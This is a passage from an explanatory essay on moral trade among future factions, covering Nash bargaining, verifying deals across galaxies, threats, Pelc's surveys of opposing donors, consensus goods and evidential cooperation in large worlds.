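Armstrong accepts that someone may lose from a particular deal, but he replies that no one can lose more than they might have gained, and that people who don't know whom they will meet should expect to gain more than they lose over many deals. This argument works only if they really don't know. Someone who knows she is poorer than most of the people she will deal with, as a member of a 1 percent minority does, has good reason to reject the rule.

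Armstrong also objects that Nash's solution ignores power. That seems wrong for our example, because Nash's solution starts from what each side would get without a deal, and power determines that. If the minority owned nothing, the majority would have no reason to make any of the hybrid.

One objection in the comments is that people can lie about what they want. Armstrong concedes that this problem is about as bad as it could be for his rule, but Nash's rule also rewards lying. Suppose the majority claims the hybrid gives it only 0.85 when it really gives 0.9. If the minority believes this, the rule sets *f* at about 0.039. The minority then gets 0.035 instead of 0.05, and the majority really gets 0.996 instead of 0.994.

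### Checking a deal across great distances

After receiving the minority's resources, the majority could secretly switch the hybrid back to its own favourite use. With *f* at 0.056, the majority would gain about 0.006 and the minority would lose everything. The minority can't tell from a computer's output whether the computer hosts flourishing minds, so it would need to inspect the machines themselves.

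Tomasik's imagined congress could send inspectors to distant galaxies, but the inhabitants could destroy the inspectors with nobody nearby to stop them. The congress could demand proof at its next session that the inhabitants hadn't interfered with the inspectors, but Tomasik doubts that anyone could verify it. He thinks it might work better for every galaxy to contain a balance of factions, each strong enough to keep the others in check. This suits factions of similar strength, but a faction with 1 percent of the power in every galaxy could lose every local fight. It might be safer with sole control of 1 percent of the galaxies.

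Tomasik's proposal to send one compromise payload everywhere would avoid some of these problems. Under our deal, each probe would put 5.6 percent of whatever it settled into the hybrid and the rest into the majority's favourite use. If the factions had divided space into regions, each would gain by settling galaxies beyond its border. With a uniform design, a faction that sent extra probes would only spread the agreed mixture further. Both sides could also examine the instructions before launch. They would still have to make sure that nobody secretly launched a different probe and that the instructions didn't change later.

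The minority could pay in instalments and stop if the majority broke the agreement. Tomasik draws on Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played the same two-person game repeatedly. Successful programs cooperated first and retaliated if their partner didn't cooperate. The last instalment would still be risky, because the majority would have no further payment to lose.

Inspection also has to use few resources. The most the majority could gain from our deal is about 0.9 percent of all resources, so if negotiating and checking used more than that, no value of *f* would benefit both sides. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect these activities to use extremely few resources in an advanced society, where vast numbers of superintelligent delegates could look for mutually beneficial deals.

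### Bans by a majority

A majority may also be able to outvote its bargaining partner. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, the majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. How much this matters depends on what is banned.

Suppose the majority bans only the minority's favourite use, such as minds that do nothing but flourish. Without a deal, the minority would then get nothing. Nash's rule would set *f* at 0.05 instead of 0.056, and the minority would get 0.045, so the hybrid would make up for most of the harm. If the ban also covered the hybrid, the minority would get nothing and the majority would give up its own small gain from the deal. It would ban the hybrid only if it had some other reason to, as voters often do. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that people might vote to show loyalty to a social group instead of considering the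 results.

A vote to confiscate the minority's 1 percent would be worse still. The majority would then own everything and would lose by converting any of it to the hybrid. So the minority needs secure property rights even if it intends to give away all its property in the deal.

Bargaining helps a view only if somebody with resources holds it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if a few people control everything, it is less likely that any of them will hold the correct moral view. If none of them does, nobody will bargain for it.

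### Threats

Armstrong distinguishes offers, which improve on what would happen without a deal, from threats, which make that outcome worse so that the other side will make concessions to avoid it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about cruelty to animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gave her resources for something he thinks worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

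A threat can turn a bargain that helps the minority into one that harms it. Suppose the majority threatens to spend a thousandth of all resources on miserable digital minds, and the minority counts misery a hundred times as heavily as flourishing. If talks failed and the majority carried out its threat, the minority would get −0.09 and the majority 0.989. Nash's rule, applied from that starting point, sets *f* at only 0.005. The minority then gets 0.0045, less than half of what it would get if the two sides left each other alone, and the majority gets 0.9995 without creating any miserable minds.

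Caring about something makes a faction easier to extort. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

Threats that people do carry out could cancel the gains from trade more directly. The minority gained 0.04 from our deal under Nash's rule. If the minority counts misery a hundred times as heavily as flourishing, someone could wipe out that gain by devoting 1/2,500 of all resources to producing misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why bad things might count for so much. A moral view may give them more weight, or it may set a limit on how good the world can be but not on how bad. It may also take far fewer resources to produce something terrible than something equally good.

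Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people used even a small but meaningful share of future resources to carry out threats, trade would fail to bring about a mostly great future on most of the views they consider. The clearest exception is a view that caps value, subtracts bad from good before applying the cap, and doesn't weigh bad things very heavily. Without such threats, they expect trade to fall short only on linear views.

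Moorhouse and MacAskill don't establish how likely threats are, and they say they haven't studied the question closely. There is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. A legal system might prevent threats, but it isn't obvious to Moorhouse and MacAskill that all sides would accept one or that it would last. They still recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if doing so has some downsides.

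### Whether people accept moral trades

Some deals of this general kind already exist. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, a 2025 working paper by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, describes how the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987. In return, Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Governments and charities have since arranged more than 140 such swaps. As with the minority and the digital minds, people who cared strongly about something paid others to use resources differently.

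Pelc also asked Americans about a deal much like the one between Rebecca and Christopher, who both redirected their donations to Oxfam. In the first of two surveys in 2024, 2,244 people imagined that they were about to give $100 to a political cause and that someone called Taylor was about to give the same amount to the opposing cause. They could agree with Taylor that both would give to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. 86 percent said they would accept when the causes were Democratic and Republican, and 73 percent said so when the causes were for and against abortion rights.

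Pelc then tried to make the deal less appealing. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, he surveyed 2,139 Democrats and Republicans and replaced the charity with the conservation of public parks. About 83 percent still accepted, including 78 percent of strong partisans and 88 percent of moderate ones. Acceptance was almost the same whether the survey described the other donor as moderate or strongly committed.

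In Pelc's model, each dollar to a person's own party is worth *γ*, each dollar to the other party is worth −*γ*, and each dollar to the shared cause is worth *α*. If both people donate $100 to their parties, the gifts cancel out, and if both redirect the money to the shared cause, each gains 200*α*. So the deal is worth the same to a fanatic as to a moderate. But the temptation to cheat grows with *γ*. Someone who donates to her party after the other has redirected his money gets 100*γ* + 100*α*, which is more than 200*α* whenever *γ* is larger than *α*.

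This fits the main reasons people gave Pelc for hesitating. Of those considering the party deal, 27 percent said they didn't trust Taylor to keep it. Only 4 percent said the deal would betray their beliefs, and another 14 percent said people shouldn't make deals on the basis of political or moral beliefs. For the abortion deal, distrust was still the most common specific worry, at 23 percent, but 12 percent mentioned betrayal. In 2012, a law professor planned a website called RePledge to match opposing donors in this way. The Federal Election Commission approved it, but he never raised the roughly $2 million he needed to run it.

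The surveys suggest that people don't find such deals repugnant, but they are weaker evidence that people would make them, because nobody had to give up real money. The two donors also had equal sums to give, so the surveys don't show whether a large majority would let a small minority take half of the possible gain.

If factions bargain through leaders, people who would accept a deal for themselves might still turn against the leader who made it. Pelc told half the people in the first survey that members of Congress trade votes to pass each other's bills. He expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept such trades. He suggests that they disapproved of politicians trading votes and that this affected how they saw their own deal. *No Compromise* (Ryan 2017) reports three studies in which people with moralised attitudes opposed political compromises,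 gave up material gains and punished politicians who compromised.

Pelc also thinks polarisation leaves less to trade, because more and more issues become part of the same partisan dispute. If the welfare of digital minds became one side's cause, the other side might start to dislike the hybrid itself. If the majority's yield fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the minority's largest multiplier would fall from 9 to 4.5.

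A deal might in turn soften such hostility, but the evidence is thin. The abstract of *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, another version of Pelc's paper, suggests that moral trade may encourage political tolerance. In the working paper, people who had just heard that their opponent accepted the deal were slightly more tolerant of the other party and more willing to work with someone like that opponent, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

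## A million owners and a good that all of them value a little

Every bargain so far has had two sides, but a future society might divide its resources among millions of people with different aims. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor doubt that one hybrid good could usually be nearly optimal for a hundred such people. A good that fell far short of that could still be worth making, so it matters how quickly the yields fall as more parties join.

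### One design for a hundred views

We can get a rough answer by extending the model in which two groups searched many designs for a society both blissful and wise. The extension is only an illustration, and Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor don't use it. Suppose there are *n* unrelated views, and the best design on any one of them scores *M* standard deviations above a typical design, which is worth nothing. The total of *n* unrelated scores has a standard deviation of √*n*, so the highest total in a large search is about *M*√*n*. Each party gets an *n*th of that, or *M*/√*n*. Dividing by *M* gives

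yield ≈ 1/√*n*.

An equal split gives each of *n* parties only 1/*n* of the best it could have had. With a hundred parties, that is 1 percent, while the shared design gives each party 10 percent, or ten times as much.

A single design would serve some parties better than others. In a search of a million designs, the one with the highest total scores about half a standard deviation above the mean for a hundred parties on average, but their individual scores vary by about one standard deviation. Nearly a third of them would find it worse than a typical design. Because the views are linear, the parties can solve this by spreading their resources over several designs. If they use the hundred designs with the highest totals, the average yield drops from 10 percent to about 8, but each party's high and low scores average out, and nearly every party does better than under a split.

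This depends on value being a sum of scores. If value is a product of factors, the best designs are rare extremes, and the yield becomes exp(−*L*(1 − 1/√*n*)), where *L* is the natural logarithm of how many times better the best design is than a typical one. With a hundred parties and an *L* of 10, each party gets about an eightieth of what it would get from a split. Even at the most favourable *L*, the gain is only about 16 percent once we count what each party gets from the others' favourites.

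A little agreement helps a large group far more than it helps a pair. If every two views have a correlation of *r*, the additive model gives

yield ≈ √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*).

For a million parties, raising *r* from 0 to 0.01 raises the yield from 0.001 to 0.1. The split also improves, to about 0.01, because each party now gets something from everyone else's favourite. The design with the highest total is then almost exactly the one that scores best on what the million views have in common. So in a large enough group, searching for a hybrid good leads to a consensus good, which many people value for its own sake.

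### Nobles, peasants and galaxies

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor would look for consensus goods from the start. They trace the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that we might all be willing to help relieve poverty, but only if we were assured that everyone else would too.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano called such things moral public goods. In *Moral public goods* (2020), he argues that heavy taxes can be good for the people who pay them. His example is a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares about herself as much as about all the peasants together. If welfare depends on the logarithm of income, a coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself, so giving a coin away is worth only a hundredth as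 much to her as keeping it. If every noble is taxed one coin, however, she loses one coin and the peasants get a thousand, which is worth ten times as much to her as the coin she lost. So every noble has reason to vote for the tax, even though none would donate on her own.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill hers with simulations of herself or with "consensium", their name for whatever best satisfies the values everyone shares, such as civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Each owner values both linearly, but she values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as consensium, and simulations of other people hardly at all.

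Without a deal, each owner uses her galaxy to simulate herself and gets a value of 1 from it. If everyone switches to consensium, each owner gives up her favorite use of her own galaxy but gets a value of 0.001 from each of the million galaxies. Her total is 1,000, a thousand times what she would get without the deal.

For two parties, a shared use was better than a split if *a* + *b* was more than 1. For a million parties, all million yields must add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1,000. Consensium is therefore better than a split, but only because so many owners contribute to it. It isn't a hybrid good, because its yield on every view is tiny. An owner choosing alone would rather have a five-hundredth of a galaxy for her simulations than a whole galaxy of consensium.

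A newcomer with an unfamiliar view usually forces the others to compromise the hybrid's design further, but consensium's design stays the same when someone who values it joins and brings another galaxy.

The table compares the two goods at different group sizes, using the additive model with unrelated views for the hybrid. The figures are fractions of the most that each party could get.

| Number of parties | Equal split | Hybrid design | Consensium |
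|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Consensium is worse than a split for fewer than a thousand owners, and worse than the hybrid for fewer than a million. The million figure is probably too high. If value multiplies, a hybrid for a thousand unrelated views would add very little to a split, and consensium would overtake the hybrid soon after the group passed a thousand.

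People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group that shares more of their values, so a good that everyone values may still go unfunded. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor describe a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to simulations of himself, 0.01 if it benefits his nation and 0.0001 if it goes to consensium. If a billion of the world's 10 billion people share his nationality and his nationalism, a deal in which each of them gives one unit to the nation is worth 10 million to him. A deal in which all 10 billion people each give one unit to consensium is worth only 1 million to him.

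### Ten billion people with $100 trillion

The second model of Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor is the one in which rich people spend most of their money simulating themselves, now with consensium as a third choice. Person *i* spends *x* dollars on basic goods and *y* on self-simulations, and everyone together spends *g* on consensium. Her utility is

*u*ᵢ = √*x*ᵢ + 0.025*y*ᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

Each dollar of self-simulations is worth 5 billion times as much to her as a dollar of consensium. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend.

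| Who decides | Basic goods | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler owns everything | $400 | $100 trillion, less $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

As before, anyone acting alone buys $400 of basic goods and spends the rest on self-simulations, leaving nothing for consensium. When the owners act together, every other owner also contributes $1 for each $1 that one of them gives up, so she gets $10 billion of consensium, worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her. This is twice the value of a dollar of self-simulations, so she stops buying those. It also exceeds the value of another dollar of basic goods once she has $100 of them, so she cuts back on basic goods too.

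Acting together changes the owners' spending much more than it raises their utility. An owner acting alone has a utility of 260, with 20 from basic goods and 240 from self-simulations. When the owners act together, each has a utility of 505, with 10 from basic goods and 495 from consensium. Each owner moves 99 percent of her money to consensium, but her utility slightly less than doubles because 10 billion people is only twice the number needed to make consensium worth buying.

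With fewer than 5 billion people, nothing would go to consensium even if everyone cooperated perfectly. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think it quite plausible that people will value private aims a few thousand or a few million times as much as consensus goods, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion. They conclude that spreading power among that many people could be valuable, if those people can act together.

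### Why promises to pay fall through

Acting together is hard because each owner does best if everyone else contributes and she doesn't, which is called *free-riding*. In the society of a million galaxies, an owner who contributes along with everyone else gets 1,000. If she keeps her galaxy, she loses only 0.001 worth of consensium and gains 1 from her simulations, for a total of about 1,001. But if every owner does this, each is back to 1. With a hybrid good for two sides, either can threaten to withdraw and end the deal, but one owner among a million has almost no effect on whether the others continue. The others also can't withhold the benefit from her or charge her for it, as a harbour can charge ships that use its lighthouse, because she values consensium wherever it exists.

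One remedy is an *assurance contract*, in which people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires only 90 percent, each person can hope that the others will reach the threshold without her.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor model a contract for 1,000 people who value consensium at 1 percent of self-simulations. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1. Otherwise nobody pays. Someone whose signature is the 900th gets $900 of consensium, worth $9 to her, for $1, so she gains $8. If 900 others have signed already, her signature costs her $1 for nothing. She is indifferent when

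8 × Pr(exactly 899 others sign) = Pr(at least 900 others sign).

This holds if each person signs with about 89.5 percent probability, and the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time. It is also possible that nobody signs, because no one person can make the contract succeed alone.

In larger groups, people need to gain far more from a contract for it to be likely to succeed. Suppose 100 million people each value consensium at a thousandth of a percent of self-simulations. A successful contract would give each person $900 of value for $1, but it has only a 0.001 percent chance of success because one signature hardly ever decides the outcome. Even if each person signs with a probability of about 90 percent, the chance that exactly one more signature is needed is at most about 1 in 7,500. Signing is therefore worth about 12 cents to each person, while its expected cost is about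 50 cents, since the others reach the threshold on their own about half the time. If people valued consensium a hundred times more, signing would be worth about $12, and the contract would have a 99 percent chance of success in the model.

Some contracts also pay signers a small sum if too few people sign. This makes signing slightly more attractive, but it doesn't change people's reason for free-riding, which is the hope that the contract will succeed without them. Quadratic funding, which matches people's donations, needs someone outside the group to supply the matching money. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also cite a proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some kinds of one-round schemes, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes. They have looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people could see who had already paid.

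A contract that required everyone's signature might work if people were perfectly rational and could read one another's preferences. Its designer would leave out anyone who was going to refuse. But a person who foresaw this could alter her mind so that she no longer cared about consensium. The designer would then leave her out, and the others would pay for what she used to value. If everyone did the same, nobody would be left to pay. The designer could announce that the deal required a signature from everyone who had ever cared about consensium, so that altering one's mind would only wreck the deal. That would require a reliable record of people's past values, and people might rush to change their values before the announcement.

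### Taxes and elections

Because of these problems, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think the best approach so far is a government that can tax people and spend the money on consensus goods. Social pressure can work in a community of hundreds or thousands, but probably not among billions. Taxes have drawbacks too, since people may have to pay for things they don't value, and a minority's favourite public goods may get no funding. They therefore want power spread widely among people but not among millions of independent states, which would have no way to make one another contribute.

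Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *Liberalism Forever* that democracies have a further reason to provide public goods. They draw on *selectorate theory*, which assumes that leaders want to stay in power and need the support of a *winning coalition* to do so. An autocrat can tax everyone and buy the loyalty of a few generals with private gifts. A democratic leader needs about half the voters, and private gifts to that many people are expensive, so public goods become the cheapest way to keep their support. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future.

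We can use the numbers from the second model to check whether this works for consensium. Suppose a leader taxes 10 billion people $1 each. If she spends the $10 billion on consensium, it's worth 0.05 to everyone. If she hands it to a winning coalition of 5 billion, each member gets $2, which is also worth 0.05 if they spend it on self-simulations. So if she needs the support of just over half the population, consensium is slightly better for her supporters than handouts. If she needed only a billion supporters, handouts would be worth 0.25 to each of them, and she would buy no consensium. The incentive Goldstein and Salib describe is real, but it favors a good that people value this little only when the winning coalition is very large.

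They also expect AI to make contracts much cheaper to negotiate and enforce, and cite the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Cheaper contracts would help two factions check each other's computers, but they would help less with free-riding, because in the assurance model signing and enforcement already cost nothing and the contract still usually fails.

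Goldstein and Salib also object that the claim that linear views leave little to trade treats the total amount of resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Faster progress would leave more for both, because more galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. This is a good reason to expect trade between linear views, but it doesn't make a split any worse relative to a hybrid good, since a tenth more galaxies would give the parties a tenth more value under either arrangement.

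One commenter on Christiano's *Moral public goods* argues that if donors wanted an end to poverty for its own sake, they would make more effort to coordinate. The commenter suspects that they mostly want to be seen as good people, even if only by themselves. The difficulty of getting strangers to pay explains why coordination so often fails, but it doesn't fully explain why donors don't try harder. Another commenter objects to treating the state's use of force as incidental, since force is part of how the state feeds the hungry.

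### When a lower price changes nothing

Coordination lowers the price of a consensus good, but this doesn't change how much people spend on it if they always spend a fixed share of their money on each kind of aim, as they seem to today. Suppose each of the 10 billion people always spends 5 percent on consensium. It then gets $5 trillion whether or not they coordinate, and would get the same if one person owned everything. That is more than owners in the second model would give separately, and far less than the $99 trillion they would give together.

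Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor show how such a habit could arise in a person who contains two agents, one that cares only about private aims and one that cares only about consensus goods. If both agents have diminishing returns of the same form and settle their differences by Nash's rule, the person divides her money in the same proportions however rich she is. But this requires each agent to care only about this person's spending, not everyone else's, so the consensus good is no longer really public.

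Spreading power widely can also reduce spending on a consensus good. Suppose each person's utility is √*x* + √*g*, so that both private and consensus spending have diminishing returns. A ruler who owns everything spends half of it on the consensus good. A hundred separate owners together spend only about 1 percent, because each still has pressing private wants and can leave the rest to others. If the hundred coordinate, they spend about 99 percent. So a society that divides power but fails to coordinate may do much worse than one with a single ruler.

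A single ruler sometimes leaves more for the consensus good than many owners would, even if the owners coordinate. Suppose each person first wants one unit of private goods and then wants only the consensus good. Out of 1,000 units, a ruler would take one and leave 999 for the consensus good, while a hundred equal owners would take one each and leave 900. As with the satiable majority, each person's private wants are limited, but here having fewer people to satisfy leaves more for the consensus good.

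### Whether the shared good is worth having

If the linear model is right, it matters little how selfish people are, as long as they all care at least slightly about the same thing. Nearly all resources then go to that thing, so it matters enormously what it is. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor mention sadism and nothingness as possible common goals. A coalition might also punish wrongdoers excessively or leave vast regions of space as nature preserves, which the three writers consider worthless. In those cases, it would be better if people failed to cooperate and spent their resources on themselves. The writers don't expect this to be the usual result, since most people's values aren't directly opposed. But people might agree to fill space with happy humans even if other kinds of mind could flourish more on the same resources.

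The owners may also agree less than they seem to. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But people can also agree that health and money are worth having without sharing any final goal, as with the theories of wellbeing. A million owners who all wanted to cure diseases today might have no consensium to buy once nobody was ill.

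### Cooperation without any contact

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also consider *evidential cooperation in large worlds* as a way for people to fund consensus goods without contracts or taxes. It starts from the idea that the universe, or a collection of universes, may contain huge numbers of agents who can never affect one another but make decisions in similar ways. If one of them decides to give up a dollar of private spending, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are too.

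An agent who spends a dollar on simulations of herself learns that many others are probably simulating themselves too, but she doesn't value their simulations unless those others are exact copies of her. If she spends the dollar on consensium instead, she learns that many others are probably buying it as well, and she values all of it. Her gain from choosing consensium depends on the ratio of correlated agents who share her consensus values to those who share her private ones.

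Even weak correlations between agents' choices could be enough to justify buying consensium. Suppose the ruler in the second model believes that a trillion such agents exist, and that his spending a dollar on consensium makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do so. His dollar is then evidence of about $10 billion of extra consensium, worth 0.05 to him, so he should buy consensium even though he rules alone. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think there could in principle be more than 10³⁰ dollars of consensium for each dollar given up. Free-riding also becomes unattractive, because holding back is evidence that the others are holding back too.

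The argument requires *evidential decision theory*, which tells people to choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Many philosophers think we should judge an act by what it causes. On their view, the ruler's dollar causes one dollar of consensium and doesn't affect what the distant agents do, so he should keep his money. Someone who accepts the evidential view still has to estimate how strongly strangers' decisions correlate with her own, and nobody can check the estimate. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about how often agents with the same way of deciding would have different private values. If such agents nearly always want the same private things, the ratio is close to 1 and there is little to gain.

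Evidential cooperation requires only that the partners' decisions be correlated, whereas the agreements in *Acausal normalcy* require two parties who can't communicate to each write out an argument about what the other will do. The partners could include aliens with very different bodies and histories, so anything they all valued would have unusually wide appeal. But civilisations that cooperate in this way might be similar in other respects, and they might share only a desire for survival, growth and knowledge, which are useful to almost any civilisation whether or not they are good in themselves.
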